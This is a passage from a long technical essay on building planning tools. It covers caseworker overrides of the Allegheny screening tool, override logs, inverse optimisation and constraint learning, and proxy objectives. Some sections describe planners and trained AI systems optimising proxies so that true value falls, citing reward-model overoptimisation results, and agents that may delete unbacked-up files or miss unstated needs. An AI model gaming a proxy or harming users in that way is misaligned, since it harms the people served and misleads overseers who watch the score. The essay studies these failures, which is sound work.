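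The comparison has two weaknesses. First, some records, such as who was suspected of harming the child, had changed between the decision and the recalculation. If an investigation led to the change, the "correct" score partly reflects the decision the researchers were using it to judge. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the zeros did. Second, the corrected score is still the tool's own estimate, so agreement with it shows that staff had read the history, but not that they were right to investigate. The figures on services help with the second weakness, but they exist only for families the county investigated.

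The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. A fall in overrides over the years could therefore mean that the tool has improved, or that the people who could spot its mistakes have left.

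### Overrides and racial disparities

An individual override does not show whether the worker was correcting a bias or acting on one. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) addressed this question by comparing groups. To find out what staff were adding, it compared their decisions with what would have happened if the Allegheny tool had decided alone, screening in every child with a score of 15 or more. The county had never used the tool this way and said it never automated the decisions.

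Their first results showed a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children for the tool alone, and 9 points for staff using the tool. The county then sent them better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the analysis and obtained these figures:

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
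|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff decisions had a much smaller gap than the tool would have had on its own. This result does not depend entirely on the cut-off of 15, because the corrected data imply a gap of 11.7 points if the tool had screened in only the mandatory cases. But the gap hardly changed after the tool was introduced, so "reduce" in the title means a reduction compared with letting the tool decide alone, which the county never did.

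Cheng and colleagues also accept that real differences in risk or need could justify some disparity, so a smaller gap is not automatically fairer. They could not use accuracy to settle the matter. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0 per cent of the time and staff 46.5 per cent, but in the second, staff were right more often, at 50.4 per cent to the tool's 48.4. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate. Both analyses also judged a decision by whether the child later entered foster care or was the subject of another report, a measure that staff disputed.

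A tool also corrected people's judgments in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection. Access to risk scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The scores may have prompted staff to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. An agency that assumed every override was an improvement would have missed this effect.

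Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021 to learn why the Allegheny staff disagreed with the tool. Some disagreements arose because the tool lacked relevant facts. In one case it gave its highest score, 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener thought an investigation would be useless. A screener also complained that the score didn't reflect the allegation itself, however shocking. Another said the tool could give a family a high score just after an investigation had found nothing wrong.

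Other reasons concerned what the tool predicted. Screeners wanted to know whether the child was safe now, so they asked whether there was food in the fridge and whether a parent was on drugs. The tool predicted outcomes over the next two years, using repeat reports and foster placement as proxies for danger. Staff objected to both proxies. Divorced parents sometimes report each other out of spite, so a second report need not mean the child is in danger. A child may enter foster care after an argument with a parent, without any abuse, and the county's own involvement makes removal more likely. The designers had also seen problems with repeat reports, and stopped using them as a target in the second version, introduced in late 2018.

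At least one common reason staff gave may have been partly wrong. Nine of the 13 staff said that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services. But the county had published an analysis showing that, for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits went with a lower score than similar families received. A supervisor pointed out that other records that often accompany benefits, such as public mental health treatment, could still raise the score. A builder can test an explanation like this by changing one input at a time and recalculating the score.

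The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, when staff were using a different version. The researchers also showed staff the figures on racial disparities before asking about them, so some answers may be explanations made up afterwards. Wildeman (2026) avoided this problem in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* by using word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool put too much weight on the past and had too little information about the context, and they rarely changed their decision. Their criticism may well be true, but a builder can't turn "it lacks context" into a constraint without knowing which fact was missing.

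Allegheny County still describes the tool on its website as part of call screening and has advised other places considering similar tools. Critics say that the tool learns from biased records and does not predict actual abuse, and some reject the debate about its accuracy altogether because it does not address deeper injustices. An ethical analysis on the county's website found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. The county's pages also differ on what the tool predicts, which obscures the proxy that staff objected to. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the score estimates the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, whereas another county page says the tool predicts foster care placement.

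### Keeping an override log

The Allegheny rules required supervisors to document their reasons for overriding a mandatory screen-in. Any organisation that uses a planner can do the same for all overrides. Nobody has tested the procedure below as a whole, but each part responds to a problem in the cases above. Like the record of a field test, the log should show the proposed plan, what the practitioner did instead and why. She gives the reason by choosing from a short list and adding one sentence that names the fact or aim involved. The log also needs:

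- the version of the planner and the inputs it used;
- her role and experience, and a code in place of her name;
- when she learned the fact behind the change;
- who gained or lost time, money or service;
- what happened afterwards.

The program can fill in the plan, version, inputs and codes, so the practitioner spends less than a minute on the rest. Otherwise the log will end up like the exceptional rate. The builder also needs a random sample of unchanged plans, because overrides alone can't show how often a supposed rule didn't matter.

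Suppose 20 caseworkers use the visit planner for four weeks. They receive 400 daily plans and change 60 of them. The figures are invented.

| Reason given | Changes | Caseworkers | What the builder found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter free | 18 | 9 | The interpreters confirmed 17 | Add a constraint |
| Family out at that hour | 14 | 11 | True, but the hours differ by family | Record each family's hours |
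| No time to write notes | 10 | 7 | Plans filled the whole day | Ask the manager to set a value on free time |
| Too far at the end of the day | 8 | 2 | Colleagues make the same trip | Ask the two privately before changing anything |
| Unclear or no reason | 10 | 8 | Nothing yet | Interview them |

It is reasonable to investigate once three different people have given the same reason for changing a plan. The threshold of three is a judgement, not a research finding, but counting people matters more than counting changes because one person can repeat a habit 50 times. One report is enough if the reason involves danger or a breach of the law, such as when a caseworker skips a visit because a violent ex-partner has moved back in.

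Before adding a constraint, the builder checks how often the rule holds. Twenty times in those four weeks, the planner scheduled two families who needed the same interpreter on the same day. Caseworkers changed 18 of these plans, and the interpreter confirmed the clash in 17 of those. Caseworkers followed the other two plans, and the second visit failed both times. So the rule held in 19 of the 20 cases, or 95 per cent.

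He then weighs the two possible mistakes. Let c be the average loss when the planner ignores a rule that holds, and k the loss when it obeys a rule that does not. If the rule holds in a share p of cases, adding it pays when pc > (1 − p)k, or

p > k / (c + k).

In the original example, a caseworker who discovered the clash at C's door finished with 8 points when she could have had 10, so c = 2. If the interpreter could have managed both visits, obeying the rule would have earned 10 points instead of 11, so k = 1. The rule is then worth adding if it holds more than a third of the time. However, caseworkers caught all but two of the clashes in advance. If they lose no points by catching a clash early, the average loss is about 0.2 points and the threshold rises to about 83 per cent. The interpreter rule is worth adding at either threshold. The calculation leaves out the builder's time, so a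 rule that would apply only twice a year may not be worth writing.

The calculation works for questions of fact, but someone with the authority to do so must also decide whether to adopt a new aim. Seven caseworkers wanted time for their notes, which is good evidence that the plans were too full. The manager has to decide how many visits to give up for that time.

After changing the model, the builder reruns the past month's plans to see what else the new rule alters, then watches the next month's log. If "no interpreter free" keeps appearing, the constraint is wrong or incomplete. The builder should also give every new rule a review date, so that it does not stay in the model after the reason for it is gone, like the expired supplier minimum that DeJans found.

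Workarounds need a separate check because they may not appear in the override log, which could have been empty in Milwaukee. A builder can look for scores that change soon after a complaint about payment, or that cluster just above the level where the payment rises. The builder can also have someone with no stake in the payment reassess a random sample of children. Case notes may help too. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) used a program to find recurring topics in the Milwaukee agency's notes, and identified unofficial work by caseworkers that the earlier research there had missed.

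## Inferring missing constraints from past decisions

An override log is useful largely because practitioners give their reasons in it. Most organisations also have a much bigger record of past decisions without reasons, such as years of completed routes, rosters or treatment plans. Inverse optimisation uses this record to infer an objective, constraints or both that would have produced those decisions.

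### Running a planner backwards

In their survey of the field, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, write the ordinary or "forward" problem as

minimise f(x, θ) over all x in X(θ),

where x is the decision, X(θ) is the feasible set, and θ stands for whatever the builder doesn't know, such as a weight or a limit. If x̂ is a decision that somebody actually made, the inverse problem is to find a θ for which x̂ is an optimal solution. There are usually many, so the classical method picks the one closest to the builder's first guess.

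Early methods tried to explain a single decision, according to *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015). With hundreds of decisions, there is rarely a θ that makes them all optimal. Newer methods therefore look for the θ with the smallest total error. One common measure of error is

f(x̂, θ) − the lowest possible f(x, θ),

which is how much worse the actual decision scores than the best one available. Most of these methods estimate the objective and take the constraints as known. Looking for the constraints themselves is often called constraint learning.

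Either way, the method assumes that people chose well, or nearly so, by the standard the builder is trying to recover.

### Weights from accepted cancer treatments

Radiotherapy fits this assumption better than most work. Planners try to give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it, such as the bladder and rectum in prostate cancer. Planning software balances these aims with weights, and planners have traditionally found the weights by trial and error, as *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) explains. Hospitals also have records of the treatments that clinicians accepted in the end.

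In a constructed example, three plans treat the tumour equally well:

| Plan | Dose to rectum | Dose to bladder |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 40 |
| Q | 30 | 25 |
| R | 45 | 20 |

The software minimises w × (rectum dose) + (1 − w) × (bladder dose), and the clinician accepted Q. Q scores at least as well as P only if w is at most 0.6, and at least as well as R only if w is at least 0.25, so any weight between 0.25 and 0.6 would explain the choice. The builder reasons as in the pairwise comparisons of the caseworker's free hour, but gets the answers from the files.

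Now suppose the planner was aiming for Q but ran out of time, and the clinician accepted a plan with doses of 32 and 30. Q is better for both organs, so no weight makes this plan the best. The error is smallest at w = 0.6, so the method returns that value. This estimate implies that the planner cared more about the rectum, even if the planner cared more about the bladder and the doses were higher only because time ran out.

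*Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* accepts that past treatments may not be exactly optimal. It finds weights that reproduce each historical prostate treatment as closely as possible, and compares how well several inverse methods preserve the clinical measures. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) reports that weights inferred by an earlier team led to clinically acceptable treatments. These results suggest that inferred weights can reproduce the standard of past plans, but don't show that patients would do better.

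Radiotherapy planners already know which organs matter and can calculate the dose to each. If a model instead lacks a constraint that planners follow, the inferred weights can become meaningless. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 15 products and three factories. The simulated planner maximised total return but never made more than five products in one factory. When the model allowed for such a rule, the method gave total return a weight of 48.8 and two irrelevant aims a weight of 1 each. When it did not, all three weights came out at 1, so the planner's aim could not be identified from them.

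### One correction with several explanations

*TACIT* gives a small example of a missing constraint. A manufacturer makes x motors and y machines, and the planner must

maximise 2x + 5y, subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4,

where x and y are whole numbers, zero or more. The first constraint is production capacity and the second is handling. The best plan is (0, 3), which scores 15. But every machine needs a motor, which nobody told the model, so this plan produces three machines that can't run. The user changes it to (2, 2), which scores 14.

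Adding the true rule, x ≥ y, makes (0, 3) impossible and (2, 2) the best remaining plan. Adding y ≤ 2 or x ≥ 1 instead has the same effect. Changing the objective can also make (2, 2) the best plan. If a motor is worth a points instead of 2, the user's plan scores 2a + 10. It beats (0, 3) when a is above 2.5, and it beats (3, 1), which scores 3a + 5, when a is below 5. Any value in between fully explains the correction.

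Researchers call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several models fit the data and the data can't determine which is right. A classical inverse method that took the constraints as correct would make the smallest necessary change to the weights. It would raise the value of a motor to 2.5, where the two plans tie at 15, without adding the missing constraint that machines need motors.

The explanations differ once circumstances change. Suppose both limits rise by half, to 15 and 6:

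| Explanation | New plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ y | 3 motors, 3 machines | Every machine has a motor |
| y ≤ 2 | 4 motors, 2 machines | The plan works but makes one machine too few |
| x ≥ 1 | 1 motor, 4 machines | Three machines have no motor |
| A motor is worth 3 | 0 motors, 5 machines | No machine has a motor |

A second correction, from (0, 5) to (3, 3), would rule out the last three explanations. But a model in which a motor is worth 4 points would still fit both corrections. Its error would show up only in a week with, say, a capacity of 10 and a handling limit of 5, when it would recommend five motors and no machines. More data therefore helps only if it includes situations in which the explanations lead to different recommendations.

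Constraints are particularly hard to infer because, as *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) points out, suitably tailored constraints can make any decision optimal. For example, the constraints x = 2 and y = 2 explain the user's first correction perfectly but are useless the following week.

Anyone who knows what motors and machines are would try x ≥ y first. A language model may be able to supply that knowledge, which isn't in the numbers.

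### How TACIT repairs a model

The TACIT system starts with a faulty model and a set of cases, each with the model's plan and the user's corrected version. It looks for repairs in two ways.

The first begins with an optimisation program that searches for an inequality that every corrected plan satisfies but some of the faulty model's plans break, preferring inequalities with few terms. A language model then reads the inequality alongside the rest of the model, tidies its numbers and tries to generalise it. In one staff-scheduling scenario, the hidden rule was that employees 3 and 5 never work on the same day. The search found only that they could not both work on day 7, and the language model extended the rule to every day.

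The second method starts from the meaning of the missing rule. A language model is given the faulty planning model and some corrections, and it proposes a type of rule with the numbers left blank, which an optimisation program then fills in. In a transport scenario where goods travelled in fixed batches, the language model proposed a new variable for the number of batches, and the optimisation program calculated that each batch held two units. This kind of repair can add variables that the original planning model lacked, such as the time of day in the caseworker's planner.

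TACIT tests every proposed repair on the recorded cases. It keeps a repair only if it increases the number of cases where the corrected plan is optimal or nearly optimal and the original plan is clearly worse. The language model can suggest a plausible rule, but TACIT adds it to the planning model only if it fits the corrections. TACIT also tries adjusting the objective's weights.

*TACIT* tests the system on 38 scenarios covering nine kinds of optimisation problem. In each run, the system learned from 128 cases. A repair counted as successful only if the new model's plans were feasible and within 1 per cent of the best possible score in all 256 further cases.

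With GPT-5.6-sol as its language model, TACIT repaired 30 of the 38 scenarios (78.9 per cent). The best baseline, in which the same language model rewrote the faulty model by itself, repaired 23 (60.5 per cent). A scenario counted as repaired if at least one of five runs succeeded. The average run repaired 64.2 per cent of scenarios with TACIT and 46.8 per cent with the language model alone. These averages are a better guide for a builder who runs the system once. An older approach, which imitates users' changes without looking for the underlying rule, repaired none.

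The researchers also switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed. These tests used a weaker language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and every version could adjust the weights.

| Version | Repaired in an average run | Repaired in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting weights only | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Inequalities from the search | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| Inequalities tidied and extended by the language model | 17.9% | 26.3% |
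| Proposed rules, with numbers guessed by the language model | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Proposed rules, with numbers fitted by optimisation | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| Full system | 45.3% | 63.2% |

Fitting the numbers in the proposed rules helped most, nearly doubling the success rate. The search for inequalities added less overall, but it helped with rules about particular items, such as those two employees. Adjusting the weights was rarely enough by itself. More data didn't help much either. The full system repaired 36.3 per cent of scenarios in an average run with 32 cases to learn from, 45.3 per cent with 128 and 43.2 per cent with 256.

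All of these results rest on simulated corrections. A computer produced each "user's" plan by solving a correct model hidden from TACIT, so every change had a good reason and led to the best possible plan. In one test, the researchers made the corrected plans up to 5 per cent worse than the best, and the average success rate fell from 45.3 to 40.5 per cent. But even those plans obeyed every true constraint and improved on the original. Real overrides can also come from bad habits, bias or self-interest, which the tests did not include.

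Real records may include illegal or failed plans, which could cause TACIT to drop or miss valid constraints. TACIT begins by deleting every constraint that any corrected plan breaks, so a single corrected plan with illegally long driving hours could remove the legal limit from the model. Any rule it adds must permit every corrected or accepted plan in the record. In the invented override log, caseworkers followed two plans that failed because of an interpreter clash. If the agency entered those plans as accepted, TACIT could not add the interpreter rule as a hard constraint. A builder should therefore remove failed plans from the data before running TACIT and protect legal and safety limits from deletion.

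### The Amazon routing challenge

Researchers have tried similar methods on a large set of real decisions. In 2021 Amazon and MIT held a contest to learn from drivers who often departed from the company's computed routes. Amazon said that drivers knew things its models left out, such as where to park and which roads were hard to navigate. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 teams entered and 48 qualified for the final.

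The teams received 6,112 routes that drivers had followed from 17 American depots. The routes averaged 148 stops each. The teams had to predict the order of stops on 3,072 other routes. A score of 0 meant a perfect match, and higher scores were worse.

The winners, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, looked for rules in the drivers' routes and added them one at a time to a program that minimised travel time. They measured the effect on 1,107 of the released routes that Amazon had rated as high quality:

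| Rules in the program | Score |
|---|---|
| None (fastest route) | 0.070 |
| Finish each delivery zone before starting another | 0.049 |
| Also finish each group of related zones | 0.038 |
| Also take the zones in a group in numerical order, up or down | 0.028 |
| Also follow the order of zones on a similar past route | 0.020 |

The rules relied on Amazon's zone codes, such as A-2.1D. On one route, the driver visited zones 1, 2 and 3 of group D, then zones 3, 2 and 1 of group C. Lower scores were better, and a random order of stops scored 0.915. In the contest, an earlier version of the program scored 0.0248, ahead of the second-place team's 0.0353.

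Inverse optimisation did well after the contest, once researchers gave it similar rules. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, used it to learn how strongly drivers seemed to avoid each move between zones. Their general method scored 0.0535, which would have placed 11th. Adding three rules based on the zone codes cut this to 0.0302, which would have placed second. Holani and colleagues had their program choose from a list of possible groupings, and it scored 0.0533 with the chosen rules and 0.0571 without them. In both cases, people had noticed the pattern in the codes before the method could use it.

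None of the rules covers parking or difficult roads. These were hard to learn from the data because Amazon had blurred the locations of stops to protect customers' privacy, and few stops appeared on more than one route. The score also depended mainly on the order of the zones, so a team would have gained almost nothing by learning that a loading bay was blocked. When Cook and colleagues gave their program the driver's actual zone order, it scored about 0.005, even though it still had to work out the order of stops within each zone.

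The rules may not describe the drivers' preferences. Drivers started from routes that Amazon had computed but did not release, so Cook and colleagues admit they can't tell how much of what they recovered is the drivers' behaviour and how much is Amazon's planning process. An organisation that wants to learn from its staff should therefore record both the plan they received and what they did. Otherwise it may build patterns from the old plans into its next planner, mistaking them for staff preferences.

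### Error, shortage and discrimination

The main objection to these methods is that past decisions are not always good. On the 1,107 routes, drivers took on average 12.9 per cent longer (about 23 minutes) than they would have on the fastest possible route. The slower routes may have made parking easier or reduced searching in the van, but some of the extra time may have been due to habit. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) cites research showing that drivers tend to use familiar routes even when these are not shorter or faster. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the contest ignored the cost of the routes, which is one of the industry's main concerns.

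Because the contest rewarded programs for copying the drivers closely, it even discouraged punctuality slightly. Drivers missed the promised delivery time at 647 of about 163,000 stops. When Cook and colleagues added delivery times to their best set of rules, the score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215.

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many decisions. The supermarket ordering method may have benefited from this, because it learned the general pattern in managers' changes and applied it consistently. Chan and colleagues describe a proof that, under certain conditions, an inverse method's estimates approach the best possible fit as the amount of data grows. But the best fit to what people did is the right answer only if their mistakes have no pattern. If most drivers share a bad habit, more data will make it look more like a preference.

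Another reply is to separate good decisions from bad ones before learning from them, though somebody has to judge which are which. Amazon rated 2,718 of its routes as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low, but did not disclose what the ratings were based on. Cook and colleagues favoured higher-rated routes when choosing a past route to follow. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* recommends learning from both kinds of decision, treating good ones as permitted by the constraints and bad ones as forbidden. The caseworkers' two failed visits would then be evidence for the interpreter rule instead of an obstacle to inferring it.

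Shortages are harder to deal with, because the decisions may have been the best available at the time. Suppose the caseworker's agency had one interpreter for five years. Its records fit the rules a + c ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ k equally well, where k is the number of interpreter bookings available that day, because k was always 1. When the agency hires a second interpreter, the first rule will still forbid a plan that is now possible.

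Similarly, because the Milwaukee agency had a shortage of foster homes, a method that learned from its placements could wrongly infer that caseworkers thought a lower level of care was enough. The builder can reduce this risk by recording what was available when each decision was made and by checking whether more staff or money would remove each inferred limit.

An inverse model can fit discriminatory decisions perfectly. If caseworkers had visited families in one neighbourhood less often than equally needy families elsewhere, the model could fit those visits by giving the neighbourhood's families a lower weight. More records of the same kind would only reinforce that weight. Removing the neighbourhood variable from the data might not help either, because income or travel distance could act as a proxy for it.

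*TACIT* and Holani and colleagues both favour models that people can read, which partly addresses the problem. A manager who sees that the model gives one group of families less weight can ask why and change it, whereas the same bias might go unnoticed in a neural network. WHIRL goes further by letting a manager change the record before the program learns from it, but the result then depends on her values.

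Reading a rule doesn't always reveal what is wrong with it. The rule "Employees 3 and 5 never work on the same day" may exist because they are the only two people trained to use a machine, so one must always be free to cover for the other. It may also exist because they quarrelled years ago, or because a supervisor is keeping one of them off the better-paid shifts. The schedules would look the same in each case, so the builder should ask the scheduler and both employees about the rule before adding it.

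## Giving the specification to a more capable planner

However carefully a builder questions staff, tests drafts and studies past decisions, the model will probably still omit something. Planners keep improving, and whether that makes the omission more or less harmful depends on which of their abilities have improved.

Better search may not change the plan. The caseworker's planner already finds the best of the 16 combinations of visits, so a faster computer would return the same impossible plan, A, C and D. ORION's problem is much larger, and its builders accepted routes that are good but not provably the best. Stronger search would find cheaper routes, but some would be cheaper only because they sacrifice something missing from the model.

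A planner that makes new kinds of decisions also needs constraints that nobody had to write before. For example, if a planner that only chose which visits to make starts making the phone calls too, it could wake a family at midnight unless somebody gives it a rule about calling hours.

Background knowledge has the opposite effect. A planner that knows roughly how interpreters work might check how many bookings are free without anyone telling it to.

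### When a useful proxy turns harmful

In a hypothetical example, a health worker has ten hours a week. She spends x hours phoning patients and y hours on follow-up, such as chasing a prescription that a patient said had not arrived. The true value of her week is √x + √y, so each extra hour of either task adds less than the one before. Her organisation counts only the calls, and the planner maximises x.

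| Hours of calls | Hours of follow-up | Planner's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

If she starts with two hours of calls, the planner helps at first, because she was making too few. The best week has five hours of each. Every hour the planner moves to calls after that makes the week worse, and past eight hours of calls, it is worse than her old week. The planner's score keeps rising, so a manager who watches only the score will think the week is steadily improving.

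A weak planner that got stuck at five or six hours of calls would look like a success. Its builders might then improve the search without changing the objective and turn a useful tool into a harmful one. SAHELI's proxy similarly counted weeks of listening but left out the comfort that callers gave to bereaved families.

### The theorem and its assumptions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, L attributes describe the world, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. The planner's objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a function C, which rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a minimum. In the example, C is x + y − 10 and both minimums are zero.

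The planner changes the world gradually and eventually reaches the best score available, or pushes its score up without limit. If the process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If any follow-up time remained, the planner could raise its score by moving a little of that time to calls, so it would not yet have reached the best score available. This is true however much the follow-up is worth.

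Ending at the minimum need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. If follow-up were almost worthless, a week of nothing but calls would be nearly right. Their main theorem therefore asks when the loss can be as large as one likes. Pick any level of utility, however low. The planner is certain to bring the person down to that level or below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, when the following condition holds:

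for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.

Compact means closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, the planner can fully optimize at least one incomplete objective without this guaranteed loss.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

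(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the value of a little more of it relative to the resources it uses. With two hours of calls and eight of follow-up, the sensitivity of calls is about 0.35 and that of follow-up about 0.18, so moving time to calls is a good idea. If every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, and U and C meet some further technical conditions, the set is compact.

The health worker's loss is limited, because follow-up can't fall below zero hours and even the worst full week is worth 3.16. The loss would be much greater if neglect could do lasting damage, for example by leaving an infection untreated.

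Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they give the program only two of these to maximise. In the simulation, total value rises at first and then falls below where it started, whichever two they choose.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the attributes compete. If patients who get good follow-up are more likely to answer the phone, a planner that counts answered calls does better by protecting the follow-up. The argument also assumes that the planner optimises fully, which a real one may lack the time or the power to do.

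The theorem covers missing aims but not missing facts. It assumes that every state the planner reaches is possible, whereas PAWS proposed walking across a lake. A missing fact tends to show up quickly because somebody tries the plan and it fails. A plan made without one of the aims may run smoothly, so nobody has an obvious reason to stop it.

The pattern has some experimental support. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 review of this evidence, describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained AI systems against a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. As they optimised harder, the predicted rating kept rising while the true rating peaked and then fell. The "true" rating also came from a model used in place of people, so the experiment shows that two measures can diverge when one is optimised hard, but not how much real users would lose.

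An objective can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for one constructed case, that even a slight reward for a means to an end can make a planner stay at the means and never pursue the end. The end earns a far larger reward, but reaching it commits the planner to a long period without reward, so the planner collects more on average by staying at the means.

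### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes can prevent the loss, and that a combination of them leads to the best possible outcome.

One option is to hold every unmentioned attribute fixed. Any gain in the planner's score is then a real gain, if the score reflects the true value of the attributes it covers. In the example, this is safe but achieves nothing, because the worker already uses all ten hours and the planner can't take any from follow-up. If she had started with one hour of calls, eight of follow-up and one idle, the planner could have spent the idle hour on calls, raising the true value from 3.83 to 4.24.

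However, a builder can't hold everything else fixed without a list of what that includes, and he doesn't have one. In practice, he can instead discourage large departures from what people do now, as ORION's position ranges did.

The other change is to let the person update the objective at regular intervals. Each time, she gives the planner the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a small increase would do the most good. Any improvement in the planner's score then also improves the true value, as long as the plan stays close enough to the current state. If she had two hours of calls and eight of follow-up, she would choose calls, and at five hours of each she would stop or reconsider.

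This guarantee holds only if the planner does not waste resources, meaning that it cuts an omitted attribute only to raise one the specification includes. Otherwise, it could destroy a lot of follow-up for a tiny gain in calls, and the only safe course would be to switch it off immediately. The planner must also work slowly enough for people to react. If it moved all eight hours before anyone checked, no one could stop it at five.

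Updating the objective can also stall before reaching the best outcome. Suppose the health worker has 12 hours and a third task, home visits, whose value is also the square root of the hours she spends on it. She now spends 2 hours on calls, 2 on follow-up and 8 on visits, for a true value of 5.66. The best split is 4 hours on each, for a value of 6. If the objective can mention only one task, calls and follow-up tie for the most sensitive. A planner that maximises calls might take an hour from follow-up instead of visits, which would lower the value to 5.56.

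Combining the two remedies solves this problem. At each step the objective covers the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the planner holds the others fixed:

1. Trade visits against calls, leaving follow-up alone. The split becomes 5, 2 and 5, worth 5.89.
2. Trade calls against follow-up, leaving visits alone. The split becomes 3.5, 3.5 and 5, worth 5.98.
3. Continue until all the sensitivities are equal, at 4, 4 and 4.

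The proof assumes that returns diminish smoothly and that the person can judge every sensitivity at every step. The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model knows what she values, and her only difficulty is that she can't put all of it into the objective. The caseworker has the further problem that some of what matters to her hasn't occurred to her. She may still recognise a bad day when she sees one, so reviewing drafts and keeping an override log reasonably approximate the method.

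Organisations could also limit how hard the planner optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss this approach. A planner that stopped at five hours of calls would serve the health worker very well, but a manager who could see only the number of calls would have no way of knowing to set the limit at five hours.

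### Can background knowledge fill the gaps?

The planner in the theorem has no information about what people want beyond its objective. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and what goes wrong when they don't get it. On this view, a capable planner should read a short specification as a competent new employee would and work out most of what its author left unsaid.

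The argument is strongest for general facts. PAWS's builders could have learned from almost any current language model that foot patrols can't cross lakes, and TACIT already uses a language model to suggest missing rules. The argument is weaker for local facts, such as which loading bay is blocked on market days, because the planner can learn these only if somebody has recorded them or it can ask. It is weakest for choices that someone has to make. A planner might infer from general knowledge that a poor mother's health matters more to ARMMAN than a rich one's, but that knowledge doesn't determine how many calls to move.

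Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested whether AI agents infer requirements that a user hasn't stated. An agent received a simple request and could inspect and change the apps and settings of a simulated iPhone. In one case, the user wanted to share a colleague's earphones, one ear each, to listen to a podcast. Besides connecting the earphones, the agent had to combine the left and right channels, correct a volume balance that favoured one ear, and restart the podcast, which paused when the channels were changed. In other cases, the agent could cause harm that a user would want to avoid without saying so, such as by deleting files that had no backup.

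The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the 205 scenarios. In the scenarios it failed, it still met about 47 per cent of the requirements on average. Many agents acted without first exploring the phone, even when the relevant fact was on it. Others switched on a feature but missed a setting it depended on, or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary.

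Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent of the scenarios, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5 and 33.7 per cent. Giving models more time to reason raised their pass rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. OpenAI and other companies have since released stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the best agents perform in late 2026.

The scores don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, either, because the test was harder than everyday requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter made the scenarios harder until a model failed, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. In another respect the test was easier than frontline work, because the agent could always find the missing information on the phone, whereas the interpreter rule might exist only in the caseworker's head.

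### Stated constraints and hidden conventions

A model may also fail to use a constraint that somebody has told it about. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 turn written problems into mathematical models for a conventional solver. They then changed the problems in three ways:

- They reworded the description in more complicated language, which made little difference.
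- They added a constant to the objective, which also made little difference.
- They added one or two simple constraints, which substantially reduced accuracy.

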